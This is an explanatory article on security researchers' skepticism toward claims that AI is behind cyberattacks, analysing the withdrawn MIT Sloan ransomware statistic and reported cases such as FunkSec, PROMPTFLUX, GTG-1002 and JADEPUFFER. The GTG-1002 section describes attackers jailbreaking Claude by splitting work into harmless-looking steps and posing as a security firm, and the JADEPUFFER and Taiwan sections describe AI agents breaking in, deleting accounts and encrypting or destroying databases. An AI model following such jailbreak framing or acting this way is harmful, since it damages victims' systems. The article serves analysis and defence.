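# Security researchers' skepticism of claims that AI is behind cyberattacks

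## What it means to say AI was behind an attack

Security companies, AI developers and journalists now regularly report that artificial intelligence was behind a cyberattack. They usually mean generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound and includes the language models behind chatbots. Many professional investigators of attacks think these reports are often inflated and sometimes wrong. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) reported a claim by the former National Security Agency hacker David Kennedy that more than 30 AI agents had got past a company's two-factor authentication, stolen its data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. Nobody had independently verified the incident when the article appeared. A week earlier, Coker's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reported the opposite view from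 Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint, who said that reliance on AI had led attackers to make many mistakes, with little evidence of greater sophistication.

Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins are among the best-known skeptics. Beaumont, a British researcher, named the BlueKeep flaw in Windows and joined Microsoft's threat-protection group in 2020. WinBuzzer noted at the time that he had long criticized security vendors, including Microsoft. His perspective comes from incident response, the work of finding out how intruders got into an organization and removing them. Responders see in detail what happened on the victim's machines, but much less of what the attackers did on their own machines.

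Hutchins knows more about the attackers' side. He became famous in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a fast-spreading piece of ransomware, and later pleaded guilty to charges over banking malware he had written when younger. His September 2026 essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, published under the name MalwareTech, describes more than a decade of tracking criminals' infrastructure, with access to the source code and server configurations of some of the largest operations. This rare access helps him judge what criminals have already automated, but it is less useful for judging whether a gang member is using a chatbot separately. Hutchins also works for Expel, which sells network monitoring, so he has a stake in the market whose advertising he attacks.

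### The stages of a ransomware attack

Much of the dispute concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. An attack on a company begins with initial access, the attacker's first entry into the network, for example with a stolen password or through an infected laptop. Initial access rarely gives control of much, so the threat actor (the person or group carrying out the attack) looks for a more privileged account. Hutchins describes one common way to get it. When someone logs on to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a scrambled form of the password, called a hash, in memory. If a support technician with administrator rights has logged on to the infected laptop, the attacker can copy the technician's hash and use it in place of the password on other machines.

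With those rights, the attacker spreads through the network, aiming to reach the domain controller, the server that governs everyone's accounts. "Breakout time" is security companies' term for how long the attacker takes to get from initial access to another machine or a more privileged account. The attacker next copies valuable files out of the network, then encrypts the originals on as many machines as possible. Finally, the attacker extorts the victim with a note demanding money for the decryption key, and often for keeping the stolen files private.

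A language model could help at any stage of an attack, or weeks earlier, when someone writes the tools. The phrase "AI was behind it" doesn't specify where AI was used or how much of the work it did.

### Four meanings

In the loosest sense, saying AI was behind an attack means that the attacker uses AI for something, whether or not it matters to the attack in question. An attacker would qualify by asking a chatbot to tidy up a script or to summarize documents stolen in a different attack. This definition can produce very high counts of AI attacks. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), since withdrawn, was the source of a claim that 80% of ransomware attacks are AI-driven. Hutchins objected that the paper in effect counted any attack by a group that used AI "for anything in any capacity".

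AI-written malware is malicious code written wholly or partly with a language model. Once finished, it runs like any other code, without the model. Several research teams believe the FunkSec ransomware was written partly with a language model, but it turns off Windows' built-in antivirus and deletes backup copies, as plenty of earlier ransomware did. Attackers don't need to use AI themselves to deploy such code, and a gang that rents its ransomware may not know how it was written.

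AI-calling malware queries a language model while it runs, for instance to get new code suited to the machine it has infected. The attack therefore depends on the model being available. Trend Micro, a security company, pointed out in 2026 that such malware stops working when the model's provider revokes the access key. Malware that used a model running on the victim's own computer would not have that weakness.

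In an AI-run attack, an AI agent chooses and carries out many of the steps itself. In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it assessed as the first documented ransomware operation driven from end to end by a language model, and named the operator JADEPUFFER. According to the security firm NCC Group's account of the case in Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), when a login failed, the agent deleted the account causing the trouble and created another with a simpler password, without waiting for a person.

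An AI-run attack can still have a person in charge of it. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), a reply from Hutchins's employer, cites Expel researcher Aaron Walton's point that a human operator still directed the model. That is a fair correction to headlines about ransomware with nobody behind it, but JADEPUFFER still counts as AI-run, because a person can pick the goal and leave the agent to pick the commands.

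Baciu uses a different classification in *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender. It distinguishes AI-generated attacks (a model writes the malware), AI-assisted attacks (human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster) and AI-operated attacks (AI carries out the intrusion). This usefully separates writing malware from running an attack, but it has no obvious category for malware that calls a model or for a gang that uses AI only for its correspondence.

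Ordinary malware disguised as an AI product is often counted in the same statistics, but it belongs under none of these headings. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "AI-themed brand abuse". Its collection of AI-linked samples included cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the filename. Such files do harm the people who download them, but they are not AI attacks, because they use the AI product's name only as bait.

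### Three claims and the evidence for them

Even when it is clear what a report means by AI being behind an attack, the report may be claiming that such an attack has happened, that such attacks are common, or that an attack succeeded because of AI. Reports often conflate these claims, which need quite different evidence.

One well-documented case is enough to show that something has happened. A proof of concept doesn't count, because it is code built to show that a technique works, not to attack anyone. The evidence that AI wrote a piece of malware is usually traces in the code, which can be weak. Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec variants compiled within six days and takes that pace as a sign that a model helped. It may be, but a programmer can also produce seven variants in an afternoon by changing a few settings and recompiling.

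Baciu's evidence that an agent was at work is better because it comes from behavior. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group had broken into a school in the UK. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, altered one part of it 49 seconds after that, and 47 seconds later rewrote it for a different Windows tool. A person would probably need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds whatever the size of the edit, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu concludes that a person was probably choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. But Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out a person copying and pasting between a chatbot and the victim's network. If a person did enough of that, the case would be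 better described as an attacker using AI than as an attack run by AI.

AI companies can see in their account logs what attackers asked their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware and only 54 to move from machine to machine inside a network. It would be very hard to get that breakdown from victims' computers. However, Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their data leave out attackers who use another company's model or run one on their own hardware. The logs also show little about what happened to the code afterwards. An account could get a high risk score for working malware even if nobody was known to have deployed it. The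 share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, though they also saw more requests for work inside networks that attackers had already entered.

Measuring how common AI attacks are requires a count across many potential victims, which code traces and account logs can't provide. The nearest thing available is telemetry, the records that security products send back from the machines and networks they protect. Unit 42 searched its telemetry for 405 AI-linked malware samples and found 12 of them, about 3%, on customers' machines. The rest were mostly proofs of concept, security tests and brand abuse. This is good evidence that public malware collections make AI-linked malware look more widely used than it is.

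The 3% is a share of known samples, so it does not show that AI plays a part in only 3% of attacks. Calculating a share of attacks would require a count of all attacks. Unit 42 also searched by file fingerprint, which changes whenever the file does, so its search would miss code that a model wrote afresh for each victim. It would also miss most of the 3AM intrusion, which relied largely on Windows' own tools. The records stop in June 2025, a year before Sysdig's report on JADEPUFFER and more than a year before Unit 42 published.

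Showing that AI made the difference requires comparing attacks that used AI with similar attacks that didn't, and hardly anyone has done this. Hutchins looked for a reliable benchmark comparing the breakout times of AI-powered and human attacks and found none, which leaves the claim that AI speeds up break-ins unproven but isn't evidence against it. Incident responders can at least compare a case with others they have handled. Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* describes an agent that wrote scripts to extract credentials from application settings at a stage when a ransomware operator would normally run network scanners. The variety of routes it tried stood out from the responders' other recent cases. Comparing one case with others from memory is weak evidence, but these responders see many intrusions, and their comparison counts against the skeptics' view.

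Saying that AI was behind an attack can also mean that the attack was novel or that AI let a less skilled person carry it out. Skeptics often reply that an attack used only old techniques, which is a good answer to the first claim but does not address the second. Scholes's article calls the JADEPUFFER operator distinctly unskilled, with no stored decryption keys and no bitcoin address for the ransom. The extortion was badly botched, but the operator still got as far as a destructive attack on a production database.

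An invented case illustrates the distinctions. A gang buys a stolen password and logs in to a furniture maker's network. It finds an administrator's password hash, moves through the network manually, copies the customer files and locks everything with rented ransomware that a human programmer wrote. Then a gang member asks a chatbot to translate the ransom note into German.

The gang is an AI-using attacker, but the case involves no AI-written malware, AI-calling malware or AI-run attack. Someone could truthfully report that an AI-using attacker carried out an attack, and a survey using that definition would count it, but one case doesn't show how common such attacks are. The break-in also didn't depend on AI. Without the chatbot, the gang would still have locked the furniture maker's files, but the ransom note would have been in worse German. At most, someone could argue that a fluent note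 makes victims more likely to pay, which would need separate evidence. Telemetry from the victim would show a conventional attack, and only the chatbot company might have a record of the translation. If the gang had used the chatbot to write the email that tricked an employee into giving up the password, AI could have made the difference to the break-in, because it would have contributed to initial access.

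### Automation without AI

An attack's speed is very weak evidence on its own that AI was behind it, though it is the most tempting evidence to cite. Attackers have used software that runs without human direction for decades. Hutchins's history starts with the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and by Hutchins's figures this one reached 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes.

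Emotet spread by email, taking over a victim's mail account and forging messages to the victim's contacts. Later versions also replied to threads the victim had not yet answered. It had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, but its spread was only partly automated because it depended on people falling for the messages. WannaCry, in 2017, spread without human help by using a flaw in Windows file sharing to move between and within networks. Hutchins's rough estimate is that it reached 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because he had triggered its kill switch.

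None of this involved generative AI. A worm follows instructions that its author wrote beforehand, and if they fail on one machine, it moves on to the next. Kennedy's 14 minutes could therefore be the work of AI agents or of a well-prepared script. The time alone is not enough to determine which, but records of how the attacker responded to failure might be.

Hutchins acknowledges that in targeted ransomware attacks, people still do most of the work of gaining privileges and spreading. He thinks a simple script could do it on most networks because the routes vary so little, and that gangs haven't automated it because their attacks already succeed often enough. This is part of his wider argument against the vendors' phrase "machine speed", and he may well be right about most networks. But this is only his belief, and the worms on his list don't show whether it is correct. They succeeded by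 trying the same trick on enormous numbers of machines, which is different from what an agent does when it reads an unfamiliar error message inside one company's network and works out another way in.

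## The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware

The best-known attempt to measure how common AI attacks are is the working paper by Siegel and colleagues, dated 10 April 2025. Academics use working papers to circulate research before a journal has reviewed it. Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate there. The other two authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, work for Safe Security, a cyber risk management software company that Baxi co-founded.

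The main statistic is that 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 came from "threat actors utilizing AI". This describes the attackers, and it could be true even if none of them used a language model in the attacks. The executive summary contains the much stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks and automates entire attack sequences with minimal human intervention. Someone who read only the summary would think that AI ran most ransomware attacks in 2024, which the rest of the paper doesn't measure.

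### How the figure spread

The stronger version of the claim is the one that spread. In May 2025 Stuart Madnick, the consortium's founding director, told its members' conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the meeting summary, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI and Cybersecurity*. Siegel moderated a panel at the conference that included Baxi. That summer, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) presented the 80% figure as something the researchers had been "able to determine".

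Safe Security went further, writing in its post *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* that AI is "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations", with systems that pick their targets and negotiate ransoms. The post, which ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration, also repeats the paper's unsourced figure of a 60% rise in AI-related phishing and deepfake fraud.

MIT Sloan then published an article for general readers by Zach Church, its editorial and digital media director. The original headline was "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The trade press covered the article in September. SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI* called AI "today's norm" in ransomware, and the security blogger Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence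 Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, warned that data breaches and "infrastructure overthrow" would soon follow.

### Where the 80.83% comes from

Siegel and colleagues don't explain how they collected their incidents. Safe Security's post says only that the company compiled the dataset and keeps it in its Threat Center, which is part of its product. But the paper's tables are detailed enough to rebuild the percentage. One of them, headed as the top ten "AI associated" ransomware groups, has these figures for 2023 and 2024:

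| Group | 2023 incidents | 2024 incidents | Counted as AI-enabled in the 80.83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
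| The eight counted | 2,262 | 2,272 | |
| All ten | 2,751 | 2,811 | |

The paper gives 2,272 as the number of events linked to AI-enabled threat actors and 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events. The first figure is the sum of all 2024 incidents by eight groups, and the second adds those by Play and Medusa. Both sums match exactly, which can hardly be a coincidence, so the "total" leaves out every ransomware gang active that year except ten selected groups.

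The 80.83% is therefore the share of ten gangs' attacks that eight of those gangs carried out, not a share of all ransomware attacks. The paper is inconsistent about the other two gangs, Play and Medusa. They appear in its table of AI-associated groups but not in its longer list of 29 threat actors that use AI, which is presumably why their attacks aren't counted in the 2,272. If every gang in the table were counted as its heading describes them, the share would be 100%. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, was wrong in a way its writer could not easily have guessed, because the 20% consists entirely of attacks by two gangs that the paper also calls AI-associated.

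A better denominator would lower the figure a good deal. In a note to a chart, Siegel and colleagues write that the top ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, there were about 3,500 attacks in 2024, and the eight groups' share falls to roughly 65%. Organizations that count the victims named on gangs' websites generally found more than 5,000 for 2024, which would put the share below half. Either figure would still measure only the eight gangs' share of attacks, whether or not they used AI.

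The tables have other problems. The paper dates the 2,811 incidents to 2024 in one paragraph and to 2023–2024 in the next, but the ten groups' total for both years is 5,562. One table swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta, which doesn't affect the sum. More worrying, the 2023 column lists 117 incidents for RansomHub, which emerged in February 2024, and 34 for FunkSec, which emerged late that year. The dataset may have assigned them the victims of earlier groups, but the paper has no note explaining this. The 80.83% figure doesn't include these incidents, but they are a reason to distrust the numbers used to calculate it.

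### The evidence that the groups used AI

Siegel and colleagues could have fixed the arithmetic by using a different denominator, but the label "AI-enabled" is much harder to justify. The sentence introducing the list of 29 threat actors breaks off after "the ones for whom resources represent", apparently before giving the rule for inclusion. The list has a column for each group's "attack trend", with entries such as "Ransomware, Data Exfiltration", but no column for what the group did with AI. For the list as a whole, the paper cites a Microsoft blog post and a collection kept by a GitHub user. The Microsoft post is about state-linked groups such as Forest Blizzard, which add nothing to the ransomware count.

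The paper cites one source for each of the eight ransomware groups. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, these are advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 incidents, or 75%. Beaumont wrote that CISA "never said AI anywhere", according to an excerpt in Pivot to AI's *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025). If he is right about all four advisories, the cited sources do not support three-quarters of the numerator. CISA's numbering also shows that it first issued the LockBit and ALPHV advisories in 2023, so the original versions could not have documented attacks in 2024.

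The source for Akira's 314 incidents is a page on akiradecryptor.org. The page's title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the incidents. For Cactus, the paper cites a post by the security company Darktrace on how it detected and stopped an infection. For DragonForce, it cites a page by Halcyon, another security company, about an attack on a single victim. FunkSec is the only group with a cited source that plainly asserts AI use, an analysis by Check Point Research. Security researchers disagree about how much AI helped FunkSec, but the group accounts for only 74 of the 2,811 incidents (2.6%).

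The paper's error is easier to see in a separate part on what "AI-powered ransomware" can do, where Siegel and colleagues treat automation, or just competent planning, as a sign of AI. They write that LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to choose the best time for encryption, often nights, weekends or holidays, but a gang could do that with a calendar. They credit Clop with AI because it encrypts valuable documents and skips system files, which a programmer can achieve with a list of file types. They also give the 2017 outbreaks WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks", though WannaCry, the worm Hutchins stopped, only followed fixed instructions.

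### Beaumont's and Hutchins's objections

Beaumont attacked the paper on his blog, DoublePulsar, and called this kind of research "CyberSlop". Hutchins then wrote on LinkedIn that he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. A few of their criticisms are themselves careless.

The best criticism is Hutchins's complaint that the paper never explains how its authors concluded that a group was using AI. He is right, and his complaint about the paper's loose definition concedes too much, because it grants that the groups used AI in some way. The paper doesn't establish even that for most of the eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* makes a similar concession when it suggests that the authors wrongly assumed any group known to have used AI was also using it to create malware. It adds that the top ransomware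 groups already have skilled in-house developers, so a model would more likely help them check code or prepare an attack. That is plausible, but gangs may use a chatbot even if they don't need one.

Both men also say the paper is wrong about groups they have followed themselves. Beaumont writes that he monitors many of the gangs and that the claim of AI use is "not true". Hutchins says he can testify that many of those he tracked for his job did not use AI. Neither lists the groups or explains how he ruled out AI use. Their experience is good evidence that AI wasn't visible in the gangs' malware or infrastructure, but much weaker evidence that no member ever asked a chatbot to debug a script, which would count as AI use under the paper's loose definition. Some of these gangs probably had members who did. The paper didn't establish the share of attacks by AI-using attackers, so it remains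 unknown, and under that definition it could be high.

Beaumont's criticism of the paper's treatment of Emotet is mostly fair. He objects that it presents Emotet as AI-driven when the malware "hasn't existed for many years". The paper attributes only "AI-like features" to Emotet and Ryuk, but it does so under a heading about the capabilities of AI-powered ransomware. Those features are guessing weak passwords and scanning for badly configured machines. Emotet also isn't ransomware, and the paper itself describes it as a loader, a program that delivers other malware. However, "many years" is a slight overstatement, because Emotet came back some months after the police takedown of January 2021.

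A weaker objection from Hutchins is that several groups the paper cites as "definitely using AI" died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model was released. The quoted phrase isn't in the paper. All eight groups behind the 80.83% have incidents in 2024, so the objection does not affect that statistic. It is partly valid for the paper's examples of AI capabilities, which include Maze (closed in 2020) and Conti (closed in 2022). But the claim about GPT is false as written. OpenAI released the first GPT model in June 2018, when none of the ransomware groups named in the paper had ended and Maze had not yet started. Hutchins may have been thinking of WannaCry or NotPetya, which predate GPT but are malware, not groups, or he may have meant ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

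Beaumont's broadest argument comes from incident response. In the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he says that any serious response company will name the same old causes of break-ins, mainly stolen credentials and unpatched devices at the edge of the network. He concludes that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The persistence of those causes is a strong argument against the idea that AI has replaced the usual ways in, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Initial access is only one stage of an attack, and a gang that entered with a stolen password could still have written its ransomware with a model. Several research teams already believed that FunkSec had done something like this. Beaumont would have been safer saying that AI-written ransomware was rare and that responders had seen no sign that it mattered.

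### Siegel's ties to Safe Security

Pivot to AI reported that Beaumont also pointed out that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on Safe Security's advisory board. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* instead places two MIT professors on the company's "board" and adds that the company funds the collaboration. The difference matters because an advisory board normally has no power to run a company, but on either account readers should have been told about the connection.

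The paper's title page identifies Baxi and Raajah as Safe Security staff, but Siegel appears only under his MIT titles. The paper has no conflict-of-interest statement and does not mention funding. Its advice to defenders includes automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells. The source cited for the benefits of such measurement is an article on Safe Security's own website about how the company's product is transforming the field.

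The mistakes in the tables look more like haste than deliberate exaggeration, which would probably have been harder to spot, and none of this proves that anyone distorted the numbers to sell software. But because of their connection to the company, the authors had reason to be especially careful with a result that suited it so well. An outside reviewer would likely have caught the problem with the denominator.

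### The withdrawal

MIT Sloan took the paper down soon after Beaumont's post. Hutchins noted that the link had still worked the day before he wrote, and Pivot to AI reported the removal on 3 November 2025. In *Well, that is awkward*, TechRadar said the school was "forced to withdraw" the paper after widespread criticism from experts.

The article for general readers stayed online in a different form, as Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. An editor's note explains that it no longer refers to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note doesn't mention that the 80% figure was wrong, or that it had been the headline. A blog post by Notaspampeanas, *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, appears to preserve the earlier wording. In it, the finding about 2,800 attacks is followed by a sentence on how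 attackers use AI for malware, phishing and fake customer service calls. Church's new version omits the finding but keeps the examples as a warning from the consortium's experts. The warning is reasonable, but the article no longer offers data on how often this happens.

According to Techzine, Siegel said that a revised version was in the works and that the original was meant to draw attention to the growing use of AI in attacks and help companies think about their resilience. His explanation does not answer the criticisms of the count. Safe Security does not seem to have replied to the critics publicly.

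The revised paper does not seem to have appeared, although Infosecurity Magazine described the removal as temporary. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of the year, mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new version, and the editor's note promising an update was still posted in May 2026. Another paper co-written by Siegel and Zeijlemaker, *How Does AI Transform Cyber Risk Management?* (Zeijlemaker, Lemiesa et al., 2025), came out in September, before the withdrawal. It analyzes risk management through workshops and a study of the Colonial Pipeline attack, and does not count AI attacks.

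The consortium may yet produce better evidence. In January 2026 it won a €700,000 grant with the University of Twente and the Disem Institute for a project called CyGENT, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026). Siegel and Zeijlemaker took part in the launch. The project will use large malware collections, including VirusTotal, to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, which the 2025 paper did not do. To do this, the researchers should at least have to say what counts as a sign of AI. They still won't be able to tell from malware what percentage of ransomware attacks use AI, because a gang that used a chatbot only to plan its attack would leave no trace of it in the malware.

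## Reported cases of AI malware and AI-run attacks

### FunkSec

The MIT Sloan paper had a good source on AI use for only one ransomware gang, FunkSec. That source, Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), reported that the gang appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware gang that month. Check Point concluded that the group had probably written its tools, including its ransomware, with help from a language model.

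The main evidence is in the comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for people to read. FunkSec's were detailed and in perfect English, though its members wrote only basic English elsewhere. Compiling code into a finished program normally removes comments, but the author had uploaded part of the ransomware's source code to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. In Finch's *AI malware* (2026), the transcript of an April interview, Hutchins says it is often very hard to tell whether a model wrote a piece of malware, but quite easy when the original code is visible. He had worked out which model wrote a state-backed group's malware, partly from the emojis in it. He therefore accepts that AI-written malware exists and disputes only its importance.

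The comments in FunkSec's ransomware code show that a model probably handled it, but the author could have written the code first and then asked a chatbot to annotate it. The group also linked the ransomware to AI in public messages, but Check Point thinks it had probably given a model the finished source code and posted the reply. FunkSec also released a chatbot for criminal use, which is better evidence of its enthusiasm for AI than of how it wrote the ransomware.

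Hutchins argues that the fuss over AI-written malware is misplaced because attackers write their malware before they enter a network, so it makes no difference to the victim whether the work took three months or three hours. That is right for a gang that could have written the malware without AI, but FunkSec may not have been able to. Check Point describes the malware's author as inexperienced, and one prominent member of the group asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The ransomware is also clumsy, calling its routine for encrypting folders from five places when one would normally be enough.

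To test what AI could do for beginners, Hutchins posed as someone who knew little about coding or malware, and he mostly got programs that didn't work. FunkSec's ransomware works, but its author could evidently program a little and is closer to the middling attackers in Hutchins's tests, whose AI-written malware used common techniques that antivirus software was likely to catch. FunkSec boasted that only three antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged one version, but that is weak evidence that security products would fail to stop it once it started encrypting files.

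FunkSec's malware was probably written partly by AI. It is much less clear whether AI helped the gang reach more victims, because the gang itself claimed the figure of 85 victims, and Check Point found that some of the data the gang leaked came from earlier leaks by political hackers.

### PromptLock and malware that queries a model

In August 2025, Anton Cherepanov and Peter Strýček of the security company ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which they named PromptLock. They had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal. PromptLock used a model running locally to write parts of its code during an attack, so it didn't need an access key from an AI company.

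PromptLock was malware that called an AI model, but it turned out to be a New York University research project that nobody had used in a real attack. MalwareTech cites it as an example of vendors and news sites getting excited for weeks about a nonexistent AI threat. This criticism is fair to much of the coverage but a little unfair to ESET. Cherepanov had told The Register that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept, according to Briefly's *Here's how ransomware crims are abusing AI tools*.

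In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described several more programs that used language models. One, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's machine. Beaumont told Ars Technica that the programs showed painfully slow progress and that anyone who had paid a developer for them should want a refund. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports a more technical objection from Hutchins, that criminals have sold self-rewriting malware for years and security companies responded by watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like.

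These criticisms are strong against PROMPTFLUX but weaker against PROMPTSTEAL, another program on Google's list, because the Russian military-intelligence group APT28 used it for espionage against Ukraine. Google called this the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL queried the model for commands to collect information and documents from the infected computer. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so AI probably added little.

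### GTG-1002

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for data extortion against 17 organizations. In November, the company announced a larger campaign, which it believed was the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002.

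The attackers split the operation into steps that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company, according to Hackread's *Chinese State Hackers Jailbroke Claude AI Code for Automated Breaches*. Claude then examined the targets' systems, wrote code for the break-ins, collected passwords and documented its work. The Blaze quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80–90% of "tactical operations" independently.

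That percentage is a share of the steps and doesn't measure skill or judgment. An intrusion involves a lot of routine searching and testing, so a model could do 90% of the steps while people made most of the important decisions. The attack still fits the definition of AI-run, although Anthropic said that people chose the targets and approved the main moves, such as going from scanning a network to breaking into it.

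The press made the campaign sound more successful than it was. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into around four, but a subheading in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* states that Claude "infiltrated 30 organizations". Some skeptics treated the low number of break-ins as a reason to doubt the whole story, but it is hard to say whether four is bad without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets. Anthropic's admission that Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, is better evidence of the agent's limits.

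Beaumont and others made the stronger complaint that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders can search for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not check the attribution to China or look for further victims. A day after the announcement, Anthropic also had to correct its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had presented "physically impossible request rates" as a sign of autonomy, but ordinary scanning software easily exceeds several requests per second.

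Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted the claim for a different reason. He told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much cooperation from models that constantly frustrated everyone else. His suspicion was reasonable in 2025, but cases from 2026 have made it much less convincing. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story because it also sells AI for defense, but the story also embarrassed the company because its own product had done the spying. GTG-1002 was probably an AI-run attack, though the evidence for how much Claude did comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

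### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig made its case easier to check by publishing captured code, timestamps and server addresses from the attack in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026). The AI agent broke into an internet-facing server used for building AI applications and searched it for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate production database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. It later deleted entire databases.

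The code was full of plain-language notes explaining why the attacker was taking each step and which databases were most valuable. People rarely write such notes in commands they will use once, though a person could have pasted in code from a chatbot. The agent's responses to failure are more convincing evidence of AI. It tested two possible causes of the failed login and sent its correction 31 seconds after the attempt. Later, when a link between two databases blocked a deletion, the next command removed that obstacle. Sysdig recorded more than 600 distinct sets of commands, with corrections like these throughout.

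It is less certain that the model ran the whole operation, as Sysdig believed. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password. Sysdig never saw the agent steal the password, and Clark doesn't know where it came from. If the operator supplied it, a person had already done one of the hardest parts of the attack. Sysdig also couldn't see the agent's instructions, which may have contained a good deal of planning. Brandefense (2026), another security company, cautioned that only one vendor's research team had reported the incident.

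Expel's objection that a human still directed the model is compatible with all this. Walton was partly complaining that journalists had used Sysdig's name for the operator to refer to the agent, as Scholes reports. The encryption supports Walton's low opinion of the operator's skill. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

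The ransom note did contain a bitcoin address, contrary to Walton's other example. The address is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it. If the model supplied the address itself, Walton was right that the operator hadn't provided one, and any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

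JADEPUFFER remains a well-documented AI-run attack. The botched extortion is weak evidence that AI did less than Sysdig thought, because a competent person supervising each step would probably have saved the key.

### Other AI-run attacks in 2026

Another case soon followed JADEPUFFER. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a near-autonomous attack in July 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. In about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records. The reports on GTG-1002 and JADEPUFFER lacked this kind of confirmation from the victim's side.

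TechRadar quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software-security company Black Duck, as saying that the agents ran the intrusion from start to finish and "invented nothing new". As many as eight agents worked at once, ranking possible routes and looking online for alternatives when one failed. They got in through familiar weaknesses, including passwords based on employee ID numbers. This supports Hutchins's view that AI automates known techniques and that basic security still works. His April prediction that models would probably reach their limits before they could replace a human operator looks weaker. A "near-autonomous" attack may still involve a person, but one with much less to do than in the attacks he had in mind.

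Another 2026 case better supports the skeptics. Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who used an agent based on the DeepSeek model to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed damage came from break-ins that the attacker carried out manually, so crediting AI with that damage would be misleading.

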